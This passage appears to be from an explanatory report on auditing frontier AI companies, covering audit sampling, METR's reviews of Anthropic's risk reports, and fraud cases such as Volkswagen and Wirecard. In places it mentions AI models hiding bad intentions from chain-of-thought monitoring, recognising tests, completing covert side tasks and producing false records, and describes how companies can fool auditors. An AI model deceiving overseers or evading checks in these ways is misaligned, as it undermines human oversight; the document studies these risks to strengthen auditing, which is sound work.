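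But most changes to settings are trivial. If only one in ten could affect the conclusion, the chance that it still holds after a month rises from 14% to 82%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which changes count as material, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold is also unsettled.

Under one proposal, auditors would check each part of a company about as often as it changes. They would review governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year. They would examine training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor settings and API behaviour continuously.

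Each conclusion would also come with validity conditions, the facts that must remain true for it to hold. An auditor might write, "This chatbot reliably blocks requests for malware, provided that it runs model version 4.1 with the strict filter and cannot browse the internet." Monitoring software would compare these conditions with the live system. If the company switched on browsing, the software would immediately mark the conclusion as under review. After testing the chatbot with browsing on, the auditor could restore the conclusion, lower its assurance level or withdraw it. A separate conclusion about how the board approves releases would stay in force throughout.

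Downgrading needs to be automatic because a company has little reason to act quickly when a favourable report goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about planned changes in advance, but they caution auditors against overreacting to them. If every small update triggered a review, the report would almost always be marked "under review", and readers would soon ignore that label.

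Validity conditions also miss changes outside the company. If someone published a new way around the strict filter, the chatbot would no longer reliably block requests for malware, even though every listed condition still held. A fixed expiry date gives some protection because the auditor must look again even when nothing appears to have changed.

The IAEA already lets its conclusions lapse. In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), it announced that it could no longer draw the broader conclusion for one state. The EU (2026) regretted that the agency was again unable to draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, because circumstances outside Ukraine's control had kept inspectors from verifying some declared material. The inspectors had found no sign of a proliferation concern. AI auditors need a similar way to withdraw a conclusion without accusing the company of anything,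 or they will hesitate to withdraw one.

A long enough break in access can leave inspectors unable to reach even the narrower kind of conclusion. In January 2026, the IAEA (2026) told Iran that without declarations, reports and access to the affected facilities, it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. When findings are ambiguous, nuclear inspectors can remeasure a facility's whole stock, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes as a common but slow and costly remedy. An AI auditor who lost access to a data centre for three months could count the chips afterwards, but the count would provide no evidence of what the chips had computed in the meantime.

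## Finding honest errors in a company's account

A company that hides nothing can still give its auditor a wrong account of itself through errors, which are unintentional misstatements or omissions. Some are easy to spot, such as figures in a table that don't add up. Those that remain in a finished report tend to be subtler, because the staff who wrote it believed it was correct.

For example, a test may make too little effort to draw out a capability. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task on 2% of attempts. If staff try the task ten times, there is an 82% chance that every attempt fails and they honestly report that the model can't do it. With 200 attempts, that chance falls below 2%. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised a similar point about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had found that the model often made clear errors on tasks that needed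 more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought a much more expensive setup, such as one that took a vote over 1,000 attempts, might make it reliable on many software tasks of an hour or more. METR did not think this made the model dangerous, largely because the setup would be impractical.

Staff may also mislabel a configuration. If a results table lists the safety filters as off when they were on, the model's refusals will look like a lack of ability. Filters can be missing from live systems too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. An auditor who checked only that the filters existed and worked would have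 missed the gap.

A correct statistic may not support the claim it accompanies. People could easily trick Opus 4 with hidden instructions and simple jailbreaks, and Anthropic cited this as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR considered this barely any evidence, because a model can be easy to trick and still be capable.

Written procedures can also differ from what staff do. Suppose a company's policy requires a safety engineer to review every change to an AI agent's permissions before it takes effect. In practice, the engineers approve the week's changes together on Friday afternoon, when most are already live. The manager who wrote the policy may sincerely believe that staff follow it.

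### How auditors look for errors

Auditors can repeat a sample of the company's tests. They start by listing the tests that the company's conclusions rely on, then pick some at random and add the most important ones. For each test, they need the model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring rules. They rerun the test with the same settings to check whether the reported figure is right. Some difference is normal. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly on average, its scores on two random sets of 100 questions could easily differ by seven points by chance.

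Auditors then change the test's settings, for example by allowing more attempts, adding better tools or fine-tuning the model, because an exact copy of a weak test would repeat its mistake. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to define their own measures. Auditors can do most of this with black-box access to the tested version if they can switch off its safeguards and have the test materials. For fine-tuning, they need the weights or a company willing to run the training for them.

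Auditors can also trace a claim back to raw logs. Suppose a report states that a model failed all 50 hacking tasks in a test. The auditor finds the spreadsheet that supports the claim, then the run numbers behind it, and then opens each run's log to see which version ran, with which settings, and how each attempt ended. If nine attempts ended because a server crashed, the model failed only 41 tasks, and how it would have done on the other nine is unknown.

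The auditor should also pick runs from the logs and look for them in the report. Otherwise the auditor will miss any run that staff forgot to include. This work requires logs, configuration files and scoring code, but the auditor doesn't have to query the model.

To compare written policy with decision records, the auditor first works out what evidence each step should leave. Following the rule about agent permissions should leave a record of the request, the reviewer's name, the time of approval and the time the change took effect. If the approval came later than the change, somebody broke the rule. If it came four seconds after a very long request, the reviewer technically followed the rule but probably didn't read the request. For this, the auditor needs access to the ticketing system and approval messages, but not to any model.

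Interviews can show the auditor where to look in those records. The auditor might separately ask an engineer, a security analyst and a release manager what happens when an urgent change cannot wait for review. If the manager says this never happens but the engineer explains how to do it, the auditor should examine urgent changes first. In a joint meeting, the engineer might well have deferred to the manager. The auditor therefore needs permission to contact staff directly and speak to them without their managers present.

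In 2025, METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted to rely on, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. After Anthropic answered, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had been able to interview only one person, whose account did not substantially contradict the checklist. One interview is weak evidence, and volunteers are not a random sample. Even with random selection, if 30% of the relevant staff knew of a problem and would mention it, one interview would reveal it 30% of the time, while five would reveal it 83% of the time.

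### Relying on internal auditors

Some of this checking may already have happened inside the company. An internal audit function examines governance, risk management and controls, and reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* explains that companies design these functions to have unrestricted access to internal information, though they may outsource some or all of the work. Internal auditors could check permission changes every month, while an outside auditor might check them once a year. The paper found little evidence that assurance at frontier AI companies yet covered governance, organisational controls or compliance with their own safety frameworks.

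ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard for work other than financial audits, lets an outside auditor use internal auditors' work after evaluating it. The outside auditor has to consider whether the internal auditors' position in the company supports their objectivity, whether they are competent, and whether they work systematically, with quality control. The work must also be adequate for the outside auditor's purpose, so an internal audit that covered only policies and organisation charts could not support a conclusion about what the logs contain.

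Suppose internal auditors checked 300 permission changes and found two that nobody had reviewed. The outside auditor could recheck 30 of the 300, including those two. If the results matched and the internal auditors reported to the board, the outside auditor could reasonably trust the company's controls more. If the internal auditors instead reported to the head of the engineering team that made the changes, their findings would deserve little more weight than any other statement by the company. The outside auditor is responsible for the final conclusion in both cases.

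### How much checking is enough

To decide how much to check, accountants use the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. Multiplying these three risks gives the audit risk, the chance that a material error arises and gets past both the controls and the auditor's tests.

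The auditor chooses an acceptable audit risk, estimates inherent risk and control risk, and calculates the detection risk it can allow. If the acceptable audit risk is 5%, inherent risk is 80% and control risk is 50%, the allowed detection risk is 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If the company will not let the auditor inspect its controls, the auditor has to assume that they don't work and set control risk at 100%. The allowed detection risk then falls to 6.25%.

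Detection risk determines how many records the auditor has to sample. Suppose the company made several thousand changes to agents' permissions last year, and the auditor would consider it a material error if 5% of them went live without review. If a share p of the records are deviations, meaning that they break the review rule, the chance that a random sample of n records contains no deviations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor needs a sample large enough that this chance is no higher than the allowed detection risk.

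| Situation | Allowed detection risk | Records needed, with no deviations found |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor can inspect the controls | 12.5% | 41 |
| Auditor cannot inspect the controls | 6.25% | 55 |
| Auditor wants 95% confidence from the sample alone | 5% | 59 |

These numbers apply only if the auditor finds no unreviewed changes in the sample. If one of the 59 changes is unreviewed, the sample no longer gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. A plan that allows for one unreviewed change needs 93 records.

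By this calculation, the auditor needs only 14 more records if the company keeps its controls private. This understates the difference, because audit risk is the chance, before the audit begins, that an error will arise and everyone will miss it, while a reader wants to know how likely an error is after a clean result. By Bayes' rule, and assuming no false alarms, that chance is 7.7% after 41 clean records with inspected controls. It is 20% after 55 clean records with uninspected controls, because the auditor started with an 80% chance of an error instead of 40%. To bring the reader's risk down to 5%, the auditor would need 50 records with inspected controls and 85 with uninspected controls, a difference of 35.

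The sampling formula assumes that the auditor picks records at random from a complete list. If a manager supplies 41 convenient examples, the auditor learns almost nothing about the rest, even if the manager is honest. The list may also be incomplete by accident, perhaps because engineers make emergency changes outside the ticketing system. To check for this, the auditor can compare the number of tickets with the number of changes logged by the system the engineers changed. Sampling fails if the company deliberately withholds records.

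The auditor also has to recognise a deviation when they see it. If they overlook half of them, they need to check 83 records instead of 41. This matters a lot for subtle errors, since a mislabelled test can look exactly like a correctly labelled one until someone opens the log.

Critics of the model object that its factors are rough judgements. Nobody has a long record of past AI audits from which to calculate that inherent risk is 80%, and another auditor might reasonably choose 60% or 100%. With control risk at 50%, those choices would change the sample only from 41 records to 35 or 45. The deviation rate the auditor chooses to tolerate matters far more. Lowering it from 5% to 1% raises the sample from 41 records to 207. Even a 1% rate may be too high if one unreviewed change could give an agent access to the model weights, so the auditor should check all of the most dangerous changes and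 sample only the rest.

A more serious objection is that the factors are not independent. A rushed company probably makes more errors, reviews them less carefully and keeps worse logs for the auditor. Suppose an auditor is equally likely to face either of these companies:

| | Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk | Audit risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 70% | 20% | 5% | 0.7% |
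| Rushed company | 90% | 80% | 20% | 14.4% |
| Average | 80% | 50% | 12.5% | 7.55% |

Multiplying the three averages in the bottom row gives 5%, but the true average audit risk is 7.55%. An auditor who finds that a company was rushed should therefore raise all three estimates together. The model is still useful because it makes auditors state their assumptions, but they should not report its result as a measured probability.

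This approach also requires a claim that someone can test record by record. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing companies' safety claims is getting ahead of the science. Companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. An auditor can check permission changes by sampling them, but to assess an argument that an AI model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, someone has to read it and question its steps.

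### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has done this repeatedly for Anthropic. The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which examined sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting against its developers' intentions contributes to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. The table shows how METR's access and Anthropic's control over publication varied across four reviews.

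| Review | Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, checklist answers, one staff interview | Reviewed the text before publication; made no changes |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor point |
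| May 2026 | Risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research | Survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations, internal review, some internal monitoring results | Could redact or veto; made no redactions |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings, from the August 2026 report | Internal version of the report only | Could redact or veto; made no redactions |

METR's most useful discovery in 2025 came from asking Anthropic for more detail. METR's checklist included a question about whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model punished for writing down bad intentions may keep them but stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked how much there had been, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible. Anthropic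 then revised parts of the report.

This was probably an honest error, and METR found it without looking at training logs. But METR depended on Anthropic to check again and report what it found. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, although Anthropic explained its methods.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had fixed or answered many of the original points, though some of the published issues were new. METR argued in two of the three significant issues that Opus 4 might hide bad intentions without reasoning about them in writing, and that it might recognise tests more often than Anthropic assumed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of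 its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found a misleading statistic. Anthropic had asked 16 staff whether better tools could enable Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them thought so. Three had first answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again, and METR understood that all five had then changed their answers.

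METR also learned privately that Anthropic's experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, were flawed. Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide what it was doing, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Auditors are right to treat an error this way even when it makes the company look worse than it is, because the error raises the chance that the same staff or methods produced others.

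In another case, METR judged an issue to be less severe after a private exchange with Anthropic. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Those could have been the worst ones, but a basic human check had suggested that they were no more worrying than the rest.

Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues, none of which concerned the survey. A similar claim about the survey appeared in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and this time METR obtained the survey questions and details of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The correct result was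 that 15 people gave the model less than a 50% chance of meeting the threshold, four of them only after a follow-up, and one person did not answer. METR's own account in March had therefore also been wrong, and correcting it required a closer look at the records.

The survey would have been weak evidence even with the right count. Its lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was zero would tick the same box. The form described the relevant abilities as ones "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged staff to answer no. Anthropic also questioned only the people whose answers implied higher risk, so its corrections could only lower the apparent risk. It could have reduced this bias by also questioning a few of the 11 who had said no. METR had no reason to think these follow-up conversations put strong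 pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. Progress could still speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. Rechecking the survey would not have revealed this gap, because the conclusion would not follow even if every figure in the survey were right.

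In both March and May, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion partly for reasons that were not in Anthropic's report. In March, METR was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, it judged the report's evidence inadequate and relied substantially on its own test results and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. If METR had seen only the original report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

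A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of this. METR's agreement supports the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but it gives little reason to trust Anthropic's next report if that report uses the same methods. There is also no record of public use when a company is deciding whether to release a model, and there never will be for models it keeps internal. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed an internal model that the company had no plans to release.

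METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result, and published both its original review and an updated one that assumed the correction. It recommended that readers use the original. This is a sensible way to handle corrections, because someone who read only the updated review would think that Anthropic had presented its evidence without significant problems from the start.

The August report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the internal report, so they could judge whether its reasoning was coherent but could not trace its figures to their sources. If the report had miscounted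 another survey, they would have had no good way to notice. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), summed up the review as questioning Anthropic's methods but affirming that the risk was low.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review, as it could the March and May reviews. It did not, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication. The power to veto still weakens the evidence from a series of reviews, because the public may see only those the company is willing to have published. For the March and May reviews, Anthropic partly offset this by letting METR announce that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared.

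In November 2026, METR reviewed another section of the August report, with much wider access to non-public information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That conclusion is harder for outsiders to check because, in METR's companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

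## Detecting deliberate deception by people in the company

Two companies might each leave a failed safety test out of a report, one because a script skipped a folder and the other because a manager told staff to omit the test. The reports could be identical, but only the second company's omission is deception rather than error. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which covers fraud in financial audits, distinguishes fraud from error by whether the action that caused the misstatement was intentional. *AS 2401*, issued by the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American listed companies, makes the same distinction. Neither standard requires auditors to decide whether anyone broke the law.

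Intent matters because it changes what else the auditor should doubt. If a script skipped a folder by accident, the auditor should doubt the script's other output. A manager who deliberately deceived the auditor may have altered anything they had access to, including the documents the auditor would use to check.

Fraud can start without a plan. According to the PCAOB, three conditions are generally present when fraud occurs: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way for people to justify the act to themselves. Managers may tell themselves that a false figure is only an aggressive reading of complicated rules, or that they will correct it when results improve. At an AI company, a research lead facing a launch date might record a failed test as "inconclusive" because the team expects to fix the model next week.

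The IAASB accepts that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, even when they do their work properly. Unlike someone who mislabelled a test by mistake, someone hiding a test can watch where the auditor searches and move it, or forge the supporting documents. The PCAOB notes that audits rarely involve authenticating documents and that auditors are not trained as experts in doing so. Several employees may also agree on the same false explanation, and an outside firm may send a false confirmation to support it. The deceivers may therefore have arranged the matching accounts and tidy paperwork that normally make an auditor more confident.

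AI agents can also produce false records, and researchers have already elicited simple deceptive outputs from recent models in laboratory tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### Leaders, teams and individual employees

How an auditor can catch a deception depends on who is behind it, because people at different levels control different evidence.

| Who is deceiving | Evidence they can control | Evidence they would struggle to control |
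|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The list of systems, written representations, redactions, the choice of staff the auditor meets, and any record that staff will change on request | Records at cloud providers, banks and power suppliers; former employees; staff who refuse to take part |
| One team | Its own test settings, logs and summaries | Company-wide records of computing and spending; other teams that use the same model |
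| One employee | Their own entries, approvals and messages | Automatic system logs; colleagues' copies; a fresh run of the same work |

If one employee claims to have run tests that never happened, the auditor can probably tell from the automatic logs, and the company's leaders will usually want to know. A whole team is harder to catch because it may run the logging software for its own tests. In that case, the auditor can compare the team's account with the company's computing records. If a team reports 200 long test runs in a week but used only enough computing power for 20, its account is wrong. An executive's signed assurance helps little because the executive may sincerely believe what the team reported.

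Deception by a company's leaders is the hardest to detect. The IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) gives management and the board the main responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud, but they may be the ones committing it. They can override controls that would stop anyone else, and the PCAOB warns that they can order or persuade employees to help. An auditor who finds that those controls work well therefore learns a lot about the risk of deception by junior staff, but much less about the risk of deception by leaders.

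The report should therefore state whose deception the audit could have caught. "We would probably have noticed if a team had falsified its test logs, but not if senior executives had hidden a data centre" is much more useful than a general statement about fraud.

### Withholding, staging and forging

The simplest deception is withholding, where the company never mentions a model, an incident or a data centre. Selective disclosure is subtler, because everything the auditor sees may be true. A company might run a safety test on twenty versions of a model and hand over complete, accurate records for only the one version that passed.

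A company can also mislead by limiting the questions auditors can investigate. In METR and Redwood Research's six-day investigation at OpenAI, the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and according to Goyal and colleagues, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. A company with something to hide would want similar terms, though nothing suggests that OpenAI used these to deceive anyone.

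People can rehearse interviews as well. A lawyer might tell five engineers to describe an incident as "a logging issue". The IAASB requires auditors to investigate inconsistent answers, but well-coached staff will give consistent ones. Questions about small details are harder to prepare for. An auditor could ask each engineer who was on call during the incident and what they tried first, then compare the answers with messages the engineers sent at the time.

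Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a specially prepared test version. American regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in the car detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

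Researchers at West Virginia University, who were not looking for fraud, exposed the difference in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical issues for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. In August 2015 an employee told California's regulator the truth, against supervisors' orders. The company formally admitted the cheating in September, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models.

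An AI company could do something similar by routing requests from the auditor's account to a more cautious model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in test environments that the company can neither watch nor influence, citing regulators' emissions laboratories as a precedent. Such an environment would stop employees from adjusting the model during the test. But Volkswagen's engineers had built the deception into the cars, so it worked without their having access to the laboratory.

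Wirecard, a German payments company, deceived its auditor, EY, with forged documents. Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion in trustee accounts at two banks in the Philippines. EY approved the company's financial statements for years. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a bank in Singapore, which supposedly held much of the money at the time, to confirm the balance. In June 2020 the two Philippine banks said that the documents were fake and that Wirecard was not a customer. EY refused to sign the latest financial statements, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week after disclosing that the money was missing.

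The banks' answer settled the matter, but the pressure to ask them came from people outside the audit. A lawyer at Wirecard's Singapore office had passed documents to the Financial Times, which published a series of reports from early 2019. Germany's financial regulator initially responded by filing a criminal complaint against the newspaper's journalists. Another accounting firm, KPMG, later carried out a special investigation and could not verify much of the company's reported business.

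### Why more of the same evidence fails

Auditors can find more honest errors by reading more files and running more tests, because such errors turn up in a random sample about as often as they occur. The same approach can fail completely to detect deception when the company decides what is available to sample.

If a company has 1,000 AI systems and hides the ten that are unsafe, an auditor could examine the other 990 without error and find no unsafe systems. With a complete list, a random sample of just 100 systems would include at least one of the unsafe ones about 65% of the time.

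The company can also disclose a system but prepare it for the test. In the earlier Bayes example, a clean result from a test that catches 90% of problems cut the probability of a problem from 10% to about 1.1%. If preparation lowers the test's chance of catching the problem to 5%, a clean result cuts that probability only to about 9.5%. The auditor has learned almost nothing but may not realise it, because a clean result looks the same in both cases.

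Repeating such a test adds little, because the same trick will usually work again. Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory procedure every time, so more laboratory tests would not have exposed the deception. A single motorway drive was more informative than all of them because it did not follow that procedure.

### Audits in which the company can change the answers

Researchers have tried to prove how much a company can hide from auditors when it knows it is being audited. Most of their results are about yes-or-no classifiers and one measure of fairness, demographic parity. If a bank's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the demographic parity gap is 10 percentage points.

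In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assumed that the company answers every question truthfully during the audit. Afterwards it may switch to another model, but the new model must give the same answers to the auditor's questions, because otherwise the auditor could expose the switch by repeating them. The auditor knows what type of model the company uses and can choose each question based on earlier answers.

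The paper measures how far the company could change the gap without contradicting any of its earlier answers. If the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, the range of possible gaps has width

2 − (s₁ + s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of each group that the auditor asked about. The widest possible range is 2, from every woman approved and no man to the reverse. An auditor who asks about 10% of each group gets a range of 1.8. Even if the answers show no gap at all, the company could later use a model with a gap of 90 points in favour of either group.

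The formula does not depend on which people the auditor chose within each group, and Godinot and colleagues prove that no strategy for choosing them can beat random sampling in this setting. They obtained a similar result for models that can memorise a limited number of arbitrary answers while staying accurate elsewhere. In experiments on three datasets, using models from simple linear formulas to large collections of decision trees, more flexible models generally gave the company more room to cheat. On two of the datasets, the range came close to its maximum of 2.

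Even in this worst case, a decent random sample accurately measures the gap on the day of the audit. The guarantee fails only afterwards, and only if the company is willing to switch. An auditor who returned with new questions would have a good chance of noticing the switch.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the company answers truthfully. In its scenario, the company receives all the questions at once, recognises them as an audit, and can give the auditor different answers from the ones its users get. The auditor's only protection is a prior idea of what plausible answers look like. The paper assumes that this idea is never wrong about an honest company and that at least one fair model would fit it.

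If the company knows what the auditor expects, it can always give answers that look both fair and honest. The proof is that the company can answer using any fair model that fits those expectations. Testing with a public dataset is therefore risky, because the company can work out which answers will satisfy the auditor.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then gave the auditor a private collection of cases with known correct answers. The auditor suspects manipulation if the company's answers contain too many mistakes, because a company that changes answers to look fair will usually make some of them wrong. Models also make mistakes when nobody has changed their answers, so the auditor has to tolerate some, and the company can hide its changes among them. If the correct answers show no gap between the groups, this method cannot catch the company's best manipulation.

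The experiments used employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities. Companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on the task and how they cheated. When the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, the company could no longer cheat once the auditor asked enough questions, because good models rarely get this wrong, so the auditor could be strict. On the other tasks, the company could still hide some unfairness even when the auditor had up to 5,000 cases. Judging whether an AI agent acted recklessly seems closer to these other tasks, since honest experts would often disagree about the right answer.

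Later work tries to hide the audit questions from the company. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case in which the company could see them. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, run the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators therefore saw fewer scams, and Meta did not have to check all its advertisers.

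Very little cheating may be necessary. In an ordinary audit of 400 cases, split equally between two groups, the company can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. Suppose the auditor has slipped in k cases whose usual answers they already know, perhaps from using the public product. If the company changes m answers out of n, and each known case has a probability q of escaping the company's notice, the chance of catching it is

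1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

With five known cases and q at 80%, the auditor would catch the two changed answers about 2% of the time.

Under the new method, the company answers a much larger set of cases agreed with the auditor. The auditor then reads some of the answers through a cryptographic procedure that hides from the company which ones were read. In the ordinary audit, a company hiding a 10-point gap would need to change 20 of 400 answers, and the auditor would catch it 18% of the time. If the 400 cases are secretly selected from 2,000, the paper's formula implies that the company would need to change 310 answers and would be caught 48% of the time. The proportion of changed answers rises because a random selection could look worse than the full set, so the company has to change extra answers to be confident of passing.

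The second figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the proof shows that 310 changes are enough to pass with 95% probability, but the company might need fewer. In tests on real datasets, Godinot and colleagues found that hiding the selection often roughly doubled the chance of detection. It helped much less on a set of social media posts in which the smaller group made up only 8% of cases. On that set, the company was very likely to escape detection even with 50 known cases.

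A company can also deceive without changing any of the answers it gives auditors. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that choose among equally accurate models for selfish reasons. One method is to edit a finished model to reverse a particular decision, such as whether to approve one person's loan. On four standard datasets, the team could do this for every person but one while keeping the model's overall error within 1% of the best available. Questioning the model would not reveal the edit, but examining its training data and code would.

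The other method is to train many defensible models and keep the one that gives the answer the company wants. Even an inspection of the data and code would not reveal this, because the chosen model does result from them. Chou and colleagues were able to use either method to reverse a model's estimate of how climate change had affected wildfires in California. They conclude that an auditor can catch the cherry-picking of models only if the company registered in advance its plan for choosing one. For safety tests, a company could commit to the number of runs and the rule for choosing which to report. This would not help if the company secretly ran the tests first and wrote the plan afterwards.

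Deeper access helps the auditor when the company swaps answers. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues where the auditor could only guess from yes-or-no answers, the average score rose by 0.08 when the auditor could see the number behind each answer. It rose by a further 0.06 with the layer nearest the output and another 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. However, the simulated company supplied genuine internal numbers from the wrong question rather than forging them. A company that forged them might fool the auditor more often, but it would have to make many numbers consistent with one another.

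All these models are tiny compared with a chatbot. The problem with flexible models probably applies to chatbots too, because large language models can memorise a great deal. But a paragraph of text gives an auditor far more to check than a yes-or-no answer, so a company might find it harder to fake thousands of conversations consistently. Nobody has proved which effect matters more.

### Organisational defences and what defeats them

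The easiest defence is for the auditor to choose which records to check. For example, the auditor can pick 40 test logs from the full index and ask for them immediately, rather than accept 40 chosen by a manager. This does not work if the index omits the bad runs, or if someone has a week to edit the chosen files before the auditor receives them. A digital fingerprint of every file, taken before the auditor chooses, would expose later edits, but it would not show that the original entries were true.

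Companies find it harder to prepare for checks they can't predict. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* describe unpredictable procedures as a required part of the auditor's response to fraud risk. Accountants may count cash on an unexpected day, or look inside boxes and check that they haven't been stacked in a hollow square to make the stock look larger. If a company has ten data centres and the auditor always inspects the same three, the company can put a secret project in one of the other seven, knowing it won't be inspected. If the auditor picks three at random each year, the site of a project that stays in one place has a 30% chance of being inspected in the first year and an 83% chance of being inspected at least once in five years.

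Short-notice inspections are less effective at AI companies than at nuclear facilities, where inspectors may arrive with two hours' warning. Nobody can dismantle an enrichment plant in that time, but an engineer can stop a training run and delete its files in minutes. The inspector would still find the chips, which is useful if the company never declared them. If the company did declare them, the inspector needs to know what the chips were running before the company received notice. Surprise interviews and immediate copies of logs may therefore achieve more than inspecting the building.

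Confirmation from outside parties could have exposed Wirecard's fraud years earlier. It works only if the auditor contacts the outside party directly, using contact details that the company did not supply. It fails if the outside party colludes with the company, and a cloud provider that earns billions from one AI company has a reason to help it. The auditor must also know that the provider exists. They can look for unfamiliar suppliers in the company's payment records, but executives who are hiding a data centre could pay for it through another firm.

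Several teams can catch a deception that would fool one of them if they rely on different evidence. One team could estimate a company's training activity from invoices while another estimated it from staff messages, with neither seeing the other's figures until both had finished. If both started from the same list of projects, prepared by the company's lawyers, they would probably both miss any project left off it. They would probably also miss a deception if the company learned what the first team had asked and adjusted its story before the second team arrived.

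### Whistleblowers and bounties

Employees may know about a deception that doesn't appear in any record the auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues want protected channels for staff to report to auditors, and bounties for whistleblowers. A channel needs to bypass the company's managers, because the people who run an internal hotline may report to the person the caller is accusing.

Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a deception when more people know about it. If each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a secret shared by 50 people has a 64% chance of being reported that year. With five people, the chance is about 10%. AI may weaken this defence over time. A secret training run that once needed dozens of engineers might need only a handful who direct AI agents, and an agent may not report anything unless its developer designed it to.

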